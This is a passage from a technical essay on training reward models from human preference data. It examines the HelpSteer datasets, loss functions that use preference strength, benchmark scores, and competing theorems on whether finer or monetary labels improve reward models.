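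Zhang and colleagues found that assessors' ratings favoured opposite answers in 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting cases where everyone's preference was slight. They classified a sample of these disagreements by hand, allowing several causes for each. Differences over length contributed to 44% of them, formatting to 32%, errors in the answers to 24%, and unclear prompts and aesthetic taste to 22% each. Much of what a filter removes is therefore real disagreement about what makes a good answer, not carelessness, and the pairs left for training a reward model don't show that people are divided.

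### What the preferences added

When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, assessors still showed what Wang and colleagues call a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. The researchers take this as evidence that preferences distinguish answers more finely than a five-level scale does. This is probably true to some extent, because coarse grades often give unequal answers the same score.

But "consistent" here means only that the average of the three closest labels did not round to zero. If three assessors saw no difference and each chose "slightly better" for a random side, they would all pick the same side a quarter of the time. With five such assessors, the three labels the researchers kept would always agree, because at least three of the five must pick the same side. Assessors were also told to choose the shorter of two tied answers, which could produce unanimous preferences between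 answers that everyone found equally good. Some of the 45.5% must therefore come from the lack of a tie option and the way the researchers combined the labels.

Where the ratings did differ, the strength of the preference closely tracked the gap in helpfulness ratings, with a correlation of 0.90. The gap was 1 for 58.0% of slight preferences and 3 or 4 for 93.4% of strong ones. Bansal and colleagues instead had different people grade and compare, and the two formats favoured opposite answers in about a third of the pairs where neither produced a tie.

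One likely reason for the difference is that assessors rated and compared the answers in a single sitting. An assessor who has just given two answers a 4 and a 1 can hardly call the first only "slightly better" without noticing the contradiction, and may work out the preference from the ratings. But other features of the project would also raise the correlation. Averaging three people's labels reduces noise, and filtering removes contested pairs. The instructions also tied strong preferences to correctness, and correctness ratings correlated at 0.94 with helpfulness. To separate these causes, NVIDIA would have needed a second group of assessors who compared the answers without rating them first.

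### Two losses for strength labels

The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss uses only the direction of a preference. Meta, which develops the Llama models, had already tried to use the strength as well. As *Llama 2* (2023) describes, its assessors chose one of two answers and called it significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. Meta then subtracted a margin m from the winner's lead:

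L = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − m)

The stronger the preference, the larger the margin. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues set m to 1, 2 or 3. They also introduced a scaled loss, which uses the same number as a weight:

L = −m log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

This has the same effect as including a "much better" pair three times in the data and a "slightly better" pair once. For a pair labelled "much better" (m = 3), the losses are as follows.

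| Winner's lead in the model's scores | Ordinary loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −1 | 1.31 | 4.02 | 3.94 |
| −3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

At a lead of −1, where the model has the order slightly wrong, the two new losses are about equal, but at −3 the scaled loss is about 50% higher. At a lead of 3, where the model has the order right, the scaled loss is close to zero, while the margin loss is still as high as the ordinary loss for two equal scores, so training continues to push the scores apart. Using the margin loss thus means reading "much better" as a distance on the reward model's own scale, and the labels give no reason to set that distance at 3. A developer could instead learn the thresholds between strength labels from the data. The scaled loss assumes only that strong preferences deserve more weight, which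 seems reasonable if assessors make most of their mistakes on close pairs.

Meta's results support this view of close pairs. Its helpfulness reward model predicted 80.7% of the "significantly better" preferences on Meta's own test but only 54.7% of the "negligibly better" ones, barely above chance. The margin barely changed average accuracy, which was 62.5% without it, 63.0% with small margins and 62.9% with large ones. Meta dropped the margin for its next generation of models because, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the benefit shrank as the data grew.

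### Scores on RewardBench

Wang and colleagues trained reward models on the HelpSteer2 labels, each starting from the language model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They minimised the squared error when training on ratings. They also trained a model first on ratings and then on preferences to combine the two formats.

| Training labels | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings for helpfulness | 93.0 |
| Ratings for all five qualities | 92.4 |
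| Preferences, ordinary loss | 91.5 |
| Preferences, margin loss | 91.5 |
| Preferences, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then preferences with ordinary loss | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then preferences with margin loss | 93.0 |
| Ratings, then preferences with scaled loss | 93.7 |

The researchers conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information in the labels. Training on preferences with their strength came within 0.3 points of training on ratings, while training on preferences without their strength was 1.5 points behind. Combining ratings and preferences did best, and the gain seems to come from the preferences and not just from a second round of training. A second round using preferences inferred from the ratings scored 92.9, no better than ratings alone.

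These differences are small. RewardBench has 2,985 tasks, so 0.3 points is about nine tasks and 0.7 points about 21, if every task counts equally. At this level of accuracy, the margin of error for the difference between two models is about 1.3 points if their results are independent samples, and probably somewhat smaller because all the models faced the same tasks. But the researchers also tried three learning rates for each method, tested up to four saved versions of each model on RewardBench, and reported the highest score, so a few tenths of a point can easily be luck. After learning that 42 of their prompts might overlap with RewardBench's, they removed these and retrained the best model. It scored 93.3, a drop larger than the gap between ratings and preferences.

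The two formats also contributed different amounts of data. The ratings covered both answers to roughly 10,100 training prompts, but only 6,766 preference pairs remained for training after the researchers removed ties and disagreements. Preferences may have done well for the number of labels used, although NVIDIA also had to pay for the discarded labels.

The filtering appears to have helped. The combined model scored 93.7 with it, 92.7 without the rule against wide disagreements, and 92.3 when the researchers also used every label instead of the closest three. However, every pair in *RewardBench* (2024) has a fixed winner, so the test can't measure what a model loses when its training data leaves out contested cases.

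The benchmark consists of pairs, so it also measures exactly what Bradley-Terry training optimizes, yet ratings did at least as well. It does not measure the main advantage of ratings, which is that a score means something by itself. The model trained on ratings typically gives scores between 0 and 4, where 4 means "perfectly helpful". Scores from the best preference model ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, and an answer with a score of −15 was as likely to be chosen as rejected. A developer can therefore use the ratings model, but not the preference model, to discard all answers below a fixed standard.

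In a different test of the two losses, Zhang and colleagues trained smaller models on the HelpSteer2 ratings, either directly or after converting them into preferences, and checked how often the models matched individual assessors' preferences on 500 new pairs. Accuracy was 66.9% to 67.5% with squared error and 67.8% to 68.3% with Bradley-Terry. With 500 pairs, a gap of about one point could easily be due to chance, so the choice of loss seems to make little difference when the labels are the same.

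The gap was larger when Wang and colleagues trained a language model directly on pairs using direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 judged the results.

| Benchmark | How GPT-4 judged | Direct preferences | Preferences inferred from ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Compared two answers | 40.4 | 32.6 |
| Arena Hard | Compared two answers | 52.8 | 47.7 |
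| MT-Bench | Graded one answer from 1 to 10 | 8.66 | 8.61 |

Direct preferences were clearly better on the two benchmarks that compare answers and about equal on the one that grades them. Bansal and colleagues found the same pattern when people were the judges. Training on comparisons may teach a model what appeals to judges who compare answers, but the benchmarks also use different prompts, and a 10-point grade may be too coarse to show the improvement.

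### RewardBench since 2024

After one further adjustment, NVIDIA's combined model scored 94.1, the highest of more than 140 models on the public leaderboard on 1 October 2024. Similar or higher scores have since been reported for models about a ninth of its size. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports 93.6 for a model with 8 billion parameters. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, listed 97.8 in mid-2026 for another model of that size, from the Skywork series.

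By 2025 NVIDIA's own researchers had stopped using the test. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) call it "no longer relevant" for the best reward models, partly because it left so little room for improvement. They also point to clues unrelated to quality. In some mathematics tasks, for example, the correct answer is in a box and the wrong one follows the heading "Answer". GPT-4 decided which answer was right for some of the harder chat tasks, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's judgements.

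Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a successor, *RewardBench 2*, on which models score about 20 points lower. In most of its tasks, a reward model has to score the one good answer above three bad ones, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time instead of 50%. The best model in the paper scored 84.1. The benchmark still mostly tests whether models put answers in the right order, but one of its six parts uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. In that part, the gap in scores between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among the right ones. This comes closer to testing what strength labels record, and a model trained on forced choices between equally good answers could do badly on it.

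### How HelpSteer3 changed the collection

For its next dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, NVIDIA kept the six strength labels, the short justification, the three to five assessors per pair and the filtering. It mainly changed the assessors and the material they judged. The dataset has 40,476 pairs, more than four times as many as its predecessor, and over half of them cover science, programming or languages other than English. Assessors for these pairs needed, respectively, a relevant degree, experience as a software engineer or fluency in the language. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part.

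In *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the five-level rating became part of a written review. Assessors wrote two to ten sentences about each answer, beginning by stating whether it was "not", "slightly", "partially", "mostly" or "perfectly" helpful. The researchers say assessors were less harsh about small faults because they could look at both answers before finalising either review. NVIDIA used the reviews to train models that criticise and edit answers, for which a number alone would be of little use.

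Kappa for the new preferences was 0.890. The researchers compared this with the earlier 0.878, but the new figure includes pairs with a near-zero average, and the HelpSteer2 figure that also includes them is 0.843. The specialists' labels were more spread out, which raises weighted kappa when the typical disagreement stays the same size, so the increase from 0.843 to 0.890 doesn't show that specialists agree more.

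For general, science and programming prompts, the most common strength labels were near "better" in either direction, while those for multilingual prompts clustered around zero. A different company supplied the multilingual assessors, and the researchers suggest that each company may have trained its assessors to use the scale differently. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts were easier, so the answers differed less. Training can't be the whole explanation, because the company behind the stronger labels also supplied the HelpSteer2 assessors, whose labels clustered around zero. If assessors' habits are even part of the cause, "much better" does not have the same meaning across the dataset, and a reward model trained with a loss that assigns it a fixed value of 3 will learn some of those habits.

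The choice of assessors and prompts also had a large effect on the reward models. NVIDIA trained one model on the 8,857 programming pairs and another on the 8,063 multilingual pairs, with the same label format and scaled loss. On RM-Bench, a newer test, the programming model scored 73.5% and the multilingual model 82.4%, partly because the multilingual model favoured long answers less. That gap of 8.9 points is several times larger than any difference between ratings and preferences on RewardBench, although the two benchmarks are not directly comparable.

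## Whether recording how much better an answer is helps: two theorems and a test

For Llama 3, Meta's assessors again marked each preference with one of four strengths, but Meta used little of this detail. According to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), Meta treated "significantly better" and "better" as the same label and discarded pairs with the two weaker labels. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* says that Meta filtered out pairs with similar answers before training the reward model.

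Liu and colleagues regard this as a waste of labels that Meta had already paid for. They prove that, under one assumption, finer preference labels never do worse than two-way ones. Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *When Less Is More*, prove that discarding the strengths can give a more accurate ranking. The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about how people choose a strength.

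### Labels that are right on average

Liu and colleagues give each label a number that stands for the share of people who would prefer answer A to answer B. "A is better" counts as 1, "B is better" as 0 and "same" as 0.5. On a five-level scale, "A is slightly better" could count as 0.75. They assume that on every scale, the labels for a pair average out to the true share.

Suppose 80% of people prefer A when they have to choose. A two-way label is then 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, so its variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If assessors can also answer "same", scored as 0.5, and 60% choose A while 40% choose "same", the average is still 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, but the variance falls to 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.06. The 40% who see no difference would have split evenly if forced to choose, and the extra option removes the noise from those arbitrary choices.

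The proof generalises this example. Anyone can turn the finer labels back into two-way labels by keeping every "A is better" and tossing a coin for every "same". The loss that Liu and colleagues use is

L = −z log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) − (1 − z) log σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁))

where z is the number for the label. Because z enters only as a multiplier, the coin tosses don't change the average loss. They only add random variation that a model may fit by mistake. The paper measures this risk by Rademacher complexity, which describes how well a family of models can fit random noise, and shows that it is never higher with finer labels than with two-way ones. A lower value gives a better guarantee about performance on new data, though not necessarily a better model in any one case.

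For two-way labels, the assumption holds almost automatically. If a developer picks assessors at random, the share who choose A should match the share of people who prefer A. With finer labels, the number assigned to each label also has to be right. Suppose 80% of assessors call A slightly better, which counts as 0.75, and 20% call B slightly better, which counts as 0.25. The labels average 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65, even though 80% of assessors prefer A. The 80–20 split already reflects the disagreement among assessors, so lowering the average further for their caution makes the preference look weaker than it is.

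Liu and colleagues suggest telling assessors that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that answer. This would give the label a definite meaning, but it would ask assessors to predict a poll instead of judging two answers. The paper supports its assumption with a contest that Francis Galton described in 1907, in which 787 guesses of an ox's weight averaged 1,197 pounds, one pound below the true figure. The contestants were guessing in familiar units, which assessors of AI answers don't have.

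### An experiment with simulated assessors

To test the theory, the researchers trained two small reward models, based on Llama (1 billion parameters) and Gemma (2 billion). They ran each setting five times and measured accuracy on RewardBench, whose pairs did not come from the training data.

| Training labels | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
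| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| The exact share | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding a "same" option. For Llama, it accounted for 3.5 of the 4.3 points gained by going from two-way to five-level labels, and for Gemma the two further levels added almost nothing. On new pairs from the same source as the training data, Llama's accuracy was between 93.3% and 93.8% with all four kinds of label. The benefit also depended on the loss. With a hinge loss, which stops pushing two scores apart once the gap is large enough, Llama's RewardBench accuracy rose only from 75.8% to 76.6%.

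The strengths in this experiment came from a large reward model's scores, not from people. The researchers took about 77,000 pairs with a recorded winner and had the model score both answers in each pair. They flattened the scores to make the preferences less one-sided, converted them into shares, and drew labels at random in a way that satisfies their assumption exactly.

This procedure gives finer labels an advantage that real ones may not have. If the share is 0.65, the simulated two-way label favours the lower-scoring answer 35% of the time. The three-level label is "same" 70% of the time and favours the higher-scoring answer the other 30%, so two simulated assessors with a "same" option can never prefer opposite answers. But the ratings of NVIDIA's assessors favoured opposite answers in 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The results show how much finer labels would help if real assessors labelled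 answers as the simulated ones do.

### Strengths that say nothing about the gap

Xu and colleagues assume a particular formula for how people choose a label. Let k be the label, with positive numbers for A and negative numbers for B, and no ties. A label of 3 means that A is much better, and −1 means that B is slightly better. Let γ be the true gap in quality. Then

P(k) ∝ exp(φ(γ) + ψ(k)) if k is positive

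P(k) ∝ exp(−φ(γ) + ψ(k)) if k is negative

The function φ grows with the gap. The function ψ sets how common each strength is and has the same value for k and −k.

This formula has a consequence that makes the theorem less surprising. To find how assessors choose a strength once they have decided that A wins, divide the probability of one positive label by the sum over all positive labels:

P(k | A wins) = e^φ(γ) e^ψ(k) / [e^φ(γ) Σ e^ψ(j)] = e^ψ(k) / Σ e^ψ(j)

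The gap γ cancels, so an assessor who prefers A is just as likely to call it "much better" when the answers are almost equal as when they are far apart. Under Xu and colleagues' formula, the strength adds no information about the items once the winner is known, although they write that strengths provide more detail as well as more uncertainty.

Noise of this kind is harmful if a developer adds up the labels, as in the paper's "counting" method. If two people slightly prefer A (+1 each) and one strongly prefers B (−3), the total is −1, so B wins even though most people preferred A.

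The signal-to-noise ratio, which is the squared mean of a label divided by its variance, measures the damage. For this formula it is

SNR = m² / (1/S + 1 − m²)

where m is A's win rate minus B's, and S is the signal-to-noise ratio of the strengths alone. Suppose that A wins 70% of comparisons, so m = 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and m² = 0.16. With two-way labels the strength never varies, 1/S is zero, and the ratio is 0.16/0.84 = 0.190. With three equally likely strengths of 1, 2 and 3, the mean is 2 and the variance is 2/3, so S is 6 and the ratio is 0.16/(0.167 + 0.84) = 0.159. A developer who adds up strengths would need about 20% more comparisons for the same reliability. A finer scale makes this worse, since ten equally likely strengths would lower the ratio to 0.144.

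Xu and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, two-way labels have a negligible chance of putting two items in the wrong order compared with strengths. They extend the result to rankings of many items. However, their simulations used 50 to 1,000 comparisons per pair, and strengths did better in some of the two-item tests near the lower end of that range. InstructGPT's comparisons mostly had one judgement each. The theorem also applies only to adding up labels. A developer who fitted the formula would get the same ranking from either format, because the part of the probability that depends on the strength doesn't contain γ.

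The paper's test on real data used film ratings from the website MovieLens. For each pair of films, the researchers took the difference between each user's two star ratings. They added up either these differences or just their signs for 70% of the users, then predicted which film each remaining user preferred. The signs predicted better. But the test favours counting votes, because it scores a prediction by how many users it is right for. If 60% of users rate film A one star above film B, and 40% rate B three stars above A, adding up the differences wrongly predicts B for most users, yet recommending B might please people more in total. Liu and colleagues also define the truth by how many people prefer an answer, so in both papers a strong minority preference can only mislead.

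### Which assumption fits human labels better

Xu and colleagues' formula makes a prediction that can be tested on other data. If strength carries no information about the gap, a second assessor should agree with a "much better" preference no more often than with a "slightly better" one. *Llama 2* reports that Meta's assessors agreed more often when the answers were more distinct. Carterette and colleagues also found more agreement on preferences labelled "definitely", although the second assessor rarely chose that label too. In HelpSteer2, the strengths closely followed the gaps between ratings.

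The evidence behind the formula is weaker. Xu and colleagues point out that large differences are rarer than small ones in basketball scores, film ratings and GPT-4's ratings of AI answers. But the same pattern would appear if strength followed the true gap and most gaps were small. In basketball, for example, a much better team usually wins by more points as well as more often.

Even a moderate link between strength and quality reverses the result. Suppose the win rate is still 70%, but assessors who choose the better answer call it "much better" half the time, "better" a quarter of the time and "slightly better" a quarter of the time, while those who choose the worse answer call it "much better" a quarter of the time, "better" a quarter of the time and "slightly better" half the time. The signal-to-noise ratio of the added-up strengths is then 0.272, compared with 0.190 for two-way labels.

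Human labels therefore fit Liu and colleagues' assumption better than Xu and colleagues', though only loosely. The strength labels contain information, but "slightly better" does not necessarily correspond to 0.75, or to the same value for everyone who uses it.

### Letting the data set the thresholds

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, avoid choosing these numbers in advance. They use ordinal regression, a standard method for ordered categories. The reward model computes the gap s = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂), and a set of thresholds divides the possible gaps into the regions for each label. Training adjusts the thresholds together with the reward model. The chance that a label lies above a threshold t is

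P(label above t) = σ(s − t)

and the chance of a particular label is the difference between the values for the thresholds on either side of it. The loss is minus the logarithm of that chance for the label the assessor gave.

Keeping the pairs whose average strength rounds to zero gives HelpSteer2 seven labels, so the model needs six thresholds. With thresholds of ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3, it would predict the following labels.

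| Label | Gap of 0 | Gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A much better | 5% | 27% |
| A better | 13% | 35% |
| A slightly better | 20% | 20% |
| About the same | 24% | 11% |
| B better, by any amount | 38% | 8% |

When A wins, the label is "much better" 13% of the time at a gap of 0 and 33% of the time at a gap of 2. Under Xu and colleagues' formula, the two figures would be equal. If the assessors as a group use "much better" freely, training can lower the outer thresholds. But all assessors share one set of thresholds, so the method can't correct for differences between them.

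Afsharrad and colleagues compared this approach with the margin and scaled losses, and with soft labels, which they trace to a 2024 paper on Apple's language models. Instead of treating the preferred answer as certainly better, a soft label gives the probability that it is better, such as 0.95 for the strongest preference and 0.65 for the weakest. The formula is the same as Liu and colleagues' loss, with the probability as z. The loss is smallest when σ(s) equals the probability, so each label sets a target for the gap. A label of 0.95 pulls the gap towards 2.94 and a label of 0.65 pulls it towards 0.62, whereas the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss always rewards a larger gap. As with the margin loss, the developer has to choose the numbers.

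### Results by model

The researchers trained reward models from three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on both HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The table shows each reward model's average score over the four parts of RewardBench. "Learned thresholds" refers to the version that did best overall, where the thresholds for A and B mirror each other.

| Data and starting model | Margin | Scaled | Soft labels | Learned thresholds |
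|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 | 84.3 |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 74.9 | 80.0 | 69.4 | 77.9 |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 76.8 | 78.1 | 80.7 | 76.8 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 80.7 |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 72.7 | 75.6 | 69.9 | 74.9 |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 | 76.4 |

Learned thresholds had the highest score in three of the six rows. The scaled loss scored highest in both Mistral rows, and soft labels scored highest with Zephyr on HelpSteer2. Learned thresholds averaged 78.5 across all six rows, and the scaled loss averaged 76.8. On RM-Bench, learned thresholds came first in four of six cases and averaged 63.8. The margin loss averaged one point less and came first with Mistral on HelpSteer3.

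Each figure comes from a single training run, and the paper's other results suggest that runs vary by several points. A second version of the method lets the thresholds for A and B differ. This adds only three parameters to a model with billions, yet it averaged 75.1 on RewardBench, 3.4 points below the first version. Afsharrad and colleagues take the drop as a sign that human preferences are symmetrical, but unstable training seems a more likely cause. If preferences are symmetrical, the second version could learn nearly symmetrical thresholds and score about as well as the first. A lead of less than two points over the scaled loss is therefore weak evidence.

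An experiment with damaged labels raises further doubt about how much the strengths contributed. The researchers randomly moved a share of the strength labels up or down by one level, leaving some at the ends of the scale in place. With Llama on HelpSteer2, the RewardBench score was 84.3 for the original labels. It was 82.8, 82.9 and 80.8 when they applied this to 25%, 50% and 75% of the labels, and 84.6 when they applied it to all of them. Replacing labels with random ones, which can also reverse the winner, lowered the score to 75.7 at 50% and 53.2 at 100%.

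Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that learned thresholds make training robust to errors in the recorded strength of preferences. Another explanation is that the benchmark score depends mainly on which answer is preferred and hardly at all on exactly how strongly. Results for the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss in every row of the table would have helped separate the two explanations, but the paper uses that loss only in its analysis of errors.

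### Smaller errors and predicted strengths

That analysis compares the ordinary loss with learned thresholds, using Llama and HelpSteer2. The ordinary model misordered 433 RewardBench pairs and the threshold model misordered 282, which is 35% fewer. This is the paper's best evidence that strengths help, though it again comes from one run of each method. The count is also hard to reconcile with the main results. RewardBench has 2,985 tasks, so 282 errors would mean an accuracy of 90.6%, but the threshold model in the main table exceeded 90% in only one of the four categories.

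The paper also reports that errors became 87% smaller. When the ordinary model was wrong, it scored the worse answer 3.83 points higher on average, compared with 0.50 points for the threshold model. But the two models' scores aren't in the same units. Without a limit, training could keep reducing the threshold model's loss by enlarging its scores and thresholds together, so the researchers added a penalty on large thresholds. They show elsewhere in the paper that this also keeps the scores small. The ordinary loss had no such penalty. Multiplying all the threshold model's scores by 7.6 would make its average error as large as the ordinary model's without changing how it ranks any answers.

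A fair comparison would divide the gaps each model gives when it is wrong by the typical size of its gaps when it is right. Until someone does this, we can't conclude from the 87% figure that the threshold model is less confident when it is wrong. A small scale also isn't an advantage in itself during reinforcement learning, since a developer can adjust the penalty to match.

The third claim is that the method learns to predict the strength of a preference. In the text, Afsharrad and colleagues emphasise the validation results on HelpSteer3, where it predicted the exact label about 55% of the time and came within one level about 85% of the time. On the 448 test pairs from HelpSteer2, it was exactly right 29.7% of the time and within one level 72.5% of the time. On the HelpSteer2 pairs it had trained on, the figures were 60.2% and 95.7%, so it had evidently memorised many of the training labels.

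A useful baseline for the 29.7% is the score from always answering "about the same". About 22% of HelpSteer2 pairs have an average strength that rounds to zero, and the size of the training set suggests that the researchers kept these pairs. If they did, that constant answer would be right roughly 22% of the time. The researchers also added thresholds to models already trained with the three simpler losses, and these were exactly right only 11 to 16% of the time. Because this is below the baseline, the added thresholds probably fitted poorly, and the comparison makes joint training look better than it should.

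### Agreement as a measure of strength

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) ran a more careful test in *ResponseRank*, with 30 runs per method on different splits of the data. They used MultiPref, in which four assessors judged each pair and called their preference slight or clear. Their method uses only the order of the strengths and compares each label only with others from the same assessor, which avoids the problem that people use "clear" differently.

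Suppose that an assessor has one clear preference, where the reward model gives the winner a lead of s₁, and one slight preference with a lead of s₂. The method treats the two comparisons as items in a Plackett-Luce ranking, with the clear one first, the slight one second, and a fixed lead of zero last:

P = e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + 1) × e^s₂ / (e^s₂ + 1)

With leads of 2 for the clear preference and 1 for the slight one, P is 0.49. Swapping the leads lowers P to 0.22. Training therefore pushes both winners ahead of the losers and makes the lead larger for the clear preference. With only one comparison, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

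Stated strengths improved accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 points over the ordinary loss, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.41). Kaufmann and colleagues suggest the gain was small because self-reported strengths are noisy and because the method can learn from them only when it has both a clear and a slight preference to rank. They also tried response times, on the theory that people decide faster when the difference is large, but these did not help. Assessors also had to answer other questions for each pair, which probably obscured the time they spent on the choice itself.

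Ranking pairs by how far the four assessors agreed worked much better. It raised accuracy by 3.0 points and matched the ordinary loss with about 30% fewer pairs. This fits well with Liu and colleagues' theory, which says each label should represent the share of people who prefer an answer. Four independent choices estimate that share without asking anyone how strongly they feel. The method costs more because each pair needs several assessors, but a developer who already collects several judgements per pair, as NVIDIA does, would pay nothing extra.

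### Keeping or discarding weak preferences

Meta's decision to discard weak preferences looks reasonable if only the direction of a preference counts. A label that picks the better answer 55% of the time has a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.010, so it takes about 19 of them to match one label that is right 70% of the time. In Llama 2, Meta's reward model predicted the weakest preferences correctly only about 55% of the time.

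But a "negligibly better" label is also evidence that the two answers' scores should be close. Liu and colleagues tested how useful such information is by training on 32,768 simulated pairs and varying the share of ties. With 75% ties, only 8,192 pairs had a winner, yet RewardBench accuracy was 77.5% for Llama and 82.4% for Gemma, compared with 76.6% and 83.2% when every pair had a winner. The ties were nearly as useful as the preferences they replaced. When every pair was a tie, accuracy fell below 50%, because a model can fit such data by giving every answer the same score.

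Real ties would probably be less useful, since people often disagree about whether two answers are equal, while the simulated ties came from a consistent scoring model. Ties are also useless with the ordinary loss, which can only push scores apart. A developer who keeps weak preferences needs a loss that can also pull scores together, such as one that uses soft labels or learned thresholds, and a test that includes nearly equal answers to check whether it worked.

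## Asking assessors what an improvement is worth in money

A label such as "much better" has no fixed size, and assessors use it differently. Money at least has a unit, since $5 is five times $1. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) asked assessors how much they would pay to replace the worse of two answers with the better one. These amounts are meant to be cardinal judgements, like magnitude estimates of relevance, but each one puts a value on the difference between two answers instead of scoring a single answer.

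### Two improvements that count the same

Suppose a developer has to choose between two models whose answers differ on only two prompts. On a medical question, model A avoids a dangerous error that model B makes. On a request for an email, model B's wording is slightly more polished. Accurate comparisons give each model one win, so they don't show which model is better overall. In the paper's own example, which has three prompts, model A's medical fix is worth 100 and model B's two polished answers are worth 0.2 each. B wins two comparisons to one, although A's improvement is worth 250 times as much as B's two together.

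Whitfill and Slocum turn this into a proof that no training method can always find the best available model from comparisons between answers to the same prompt:

1. Take two developers who agree on the better answer to every prompt. Both prefer A's medical answer and B's email.
2. Let them weigh the prompts differently. One runs a health service and wants model A. The other sells a writing tool and wants model B.
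3. Their comparisons are identical, so any method trained on them gives both developers the same model.
4. Whichever model that is, one of the developers wanted the other.

Collecting more comparisons of this kind doesn't help, because the two developers agree on all of them.

The proof assumes that every label is correct, so it is not evidence that preferences are unreliable. It shows that a method must fail for some developers, but not how often it fails. It also leaves out comparisons across prompts. An assessor could say whether the medical fix matters more than the better email without giving a number, and the answer would settle the choice. The paper's theory derives cardinal values from ordinal preferences between whole models, but these preferences are hard to collect in practice, since an assessor might need weeks to decide which of two chatbots they prefer.

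A reward model trained on comparisons infers the size of the gap between two answers from how reliably assessors prefer one to the other. Whitfill and Slocum object that nearly everyone prefers a correctly spelled answer to the same answer with a spelling mistake, and sound medical advice to dangerous advice. Because both choice rates are close to 100%, Bradley-Terry training would treat the two improvements as about equally large. The same objection applies to agreement among assessors, which was the most useful measure of preference strength in the experiments of Kaufmann and colleagues.

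Grades from 1 to 5 would help only up to a point, because no improvement on a five-level scale can count for more than four times the smallest one. If the medical fix raises a grade from 1 to 5 and each polished answer raises one from 4 to 5, A gains 4 points and B gains 2 in the three-prompt example. With five polished answers, B would gain 5 points to A's 4, although the underlying values still favour A by 100 to 1.

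Such trade-offs occur during training. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation pairs while they trained a language model on comparisons. The average loss fell, but 27% of the pairs ended with a higher loss than they started with. Some of these increases may be ordinary training noise.

### Five assessors and 25,000 amounts

The researchers hired five people, some undergraduates and some freelancers who had labelled AI answers before, for about $15 an hour. The assessors compared more than 25,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH data and from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. For each pair, they put the better answer on top and entered the most they would pay to get it instead of the other, though they never actually paid. In some versions of the task, they gave the value relative to a reference improvement worth 1, and the dataset mixes both kinds of number.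 The assessors informally estimated that entering an amount made each comparison take 6 to 10% longer.

In one example with a high amount, 6.34, the worse answer to a question about data structures was the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". In an example with a low amount, 0.13, both answers were acceptable definitions of "nuclear family". These amounts look sensible, although a pass-fail mark would also have identified the bad answer in the first example.

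To train on the amounts, the researchers use the squared error of the gap:

L = (r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − w)²

where w is the amount. The table compares this with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss for an improvement worth 5 and one worth 0.2.

| Winner's lead in the model's scores | Ordinary loss | Squared error, w = 5 | Squared error, w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01 | 0 | 23.04 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 16 | 0.64 |
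| 0 | 0.69 | 25 | 0.04 |
| −1 | 1.31 | 36 | 1.44 |

The ordinary loss is the same for both improvements. With squared error, getting the large improvement wrong adds 25 times as much to the loss as getting the small one wrong, and predicting too large a lead for the small improvement also counts as an error. If the amounts are exact and cover every prompt and answer, this method always finds the best model. This theorem compares exact amounts with exact comparisons, so it doesn't show whether noisy amounts are better than less noisy comparisons.

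Before training, the researchers divided each assessor's amounts by their standard deviation. This is harmless for a single assessor, because dividing all of a person's values by the same number doesn't change which model they prefer. It is riskier when the data come from several people. Suppose one assessor enters $1, $2 and $3, and another, who happened to get more serious errors, enters $1, $10 and $19. The second set is nine times as spread out, so after the division the first person's $1 counts nine times as much as the second person's. Large random batches would make such accidents rare, but the division would still remove any real difference in how much people care, and it can't correct an assessor who exaggerates only the large amounts.

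Each pair in the training data had only one assessor, so the data can't show whether different assessors' scaled amounts match. Whitfill and Slocum report agreement of about 67% on a small separate set, but don't specify whether this is agreement on the better answer or on the amount. If it is on the better answer, it is a little below the 72.6% among InstructGPT's labelers, and agreement on the amounts is unknown. The assessors also earned bonuses for agreeing with each other, which gave them a reason to enter what they expected a colleague to enter.

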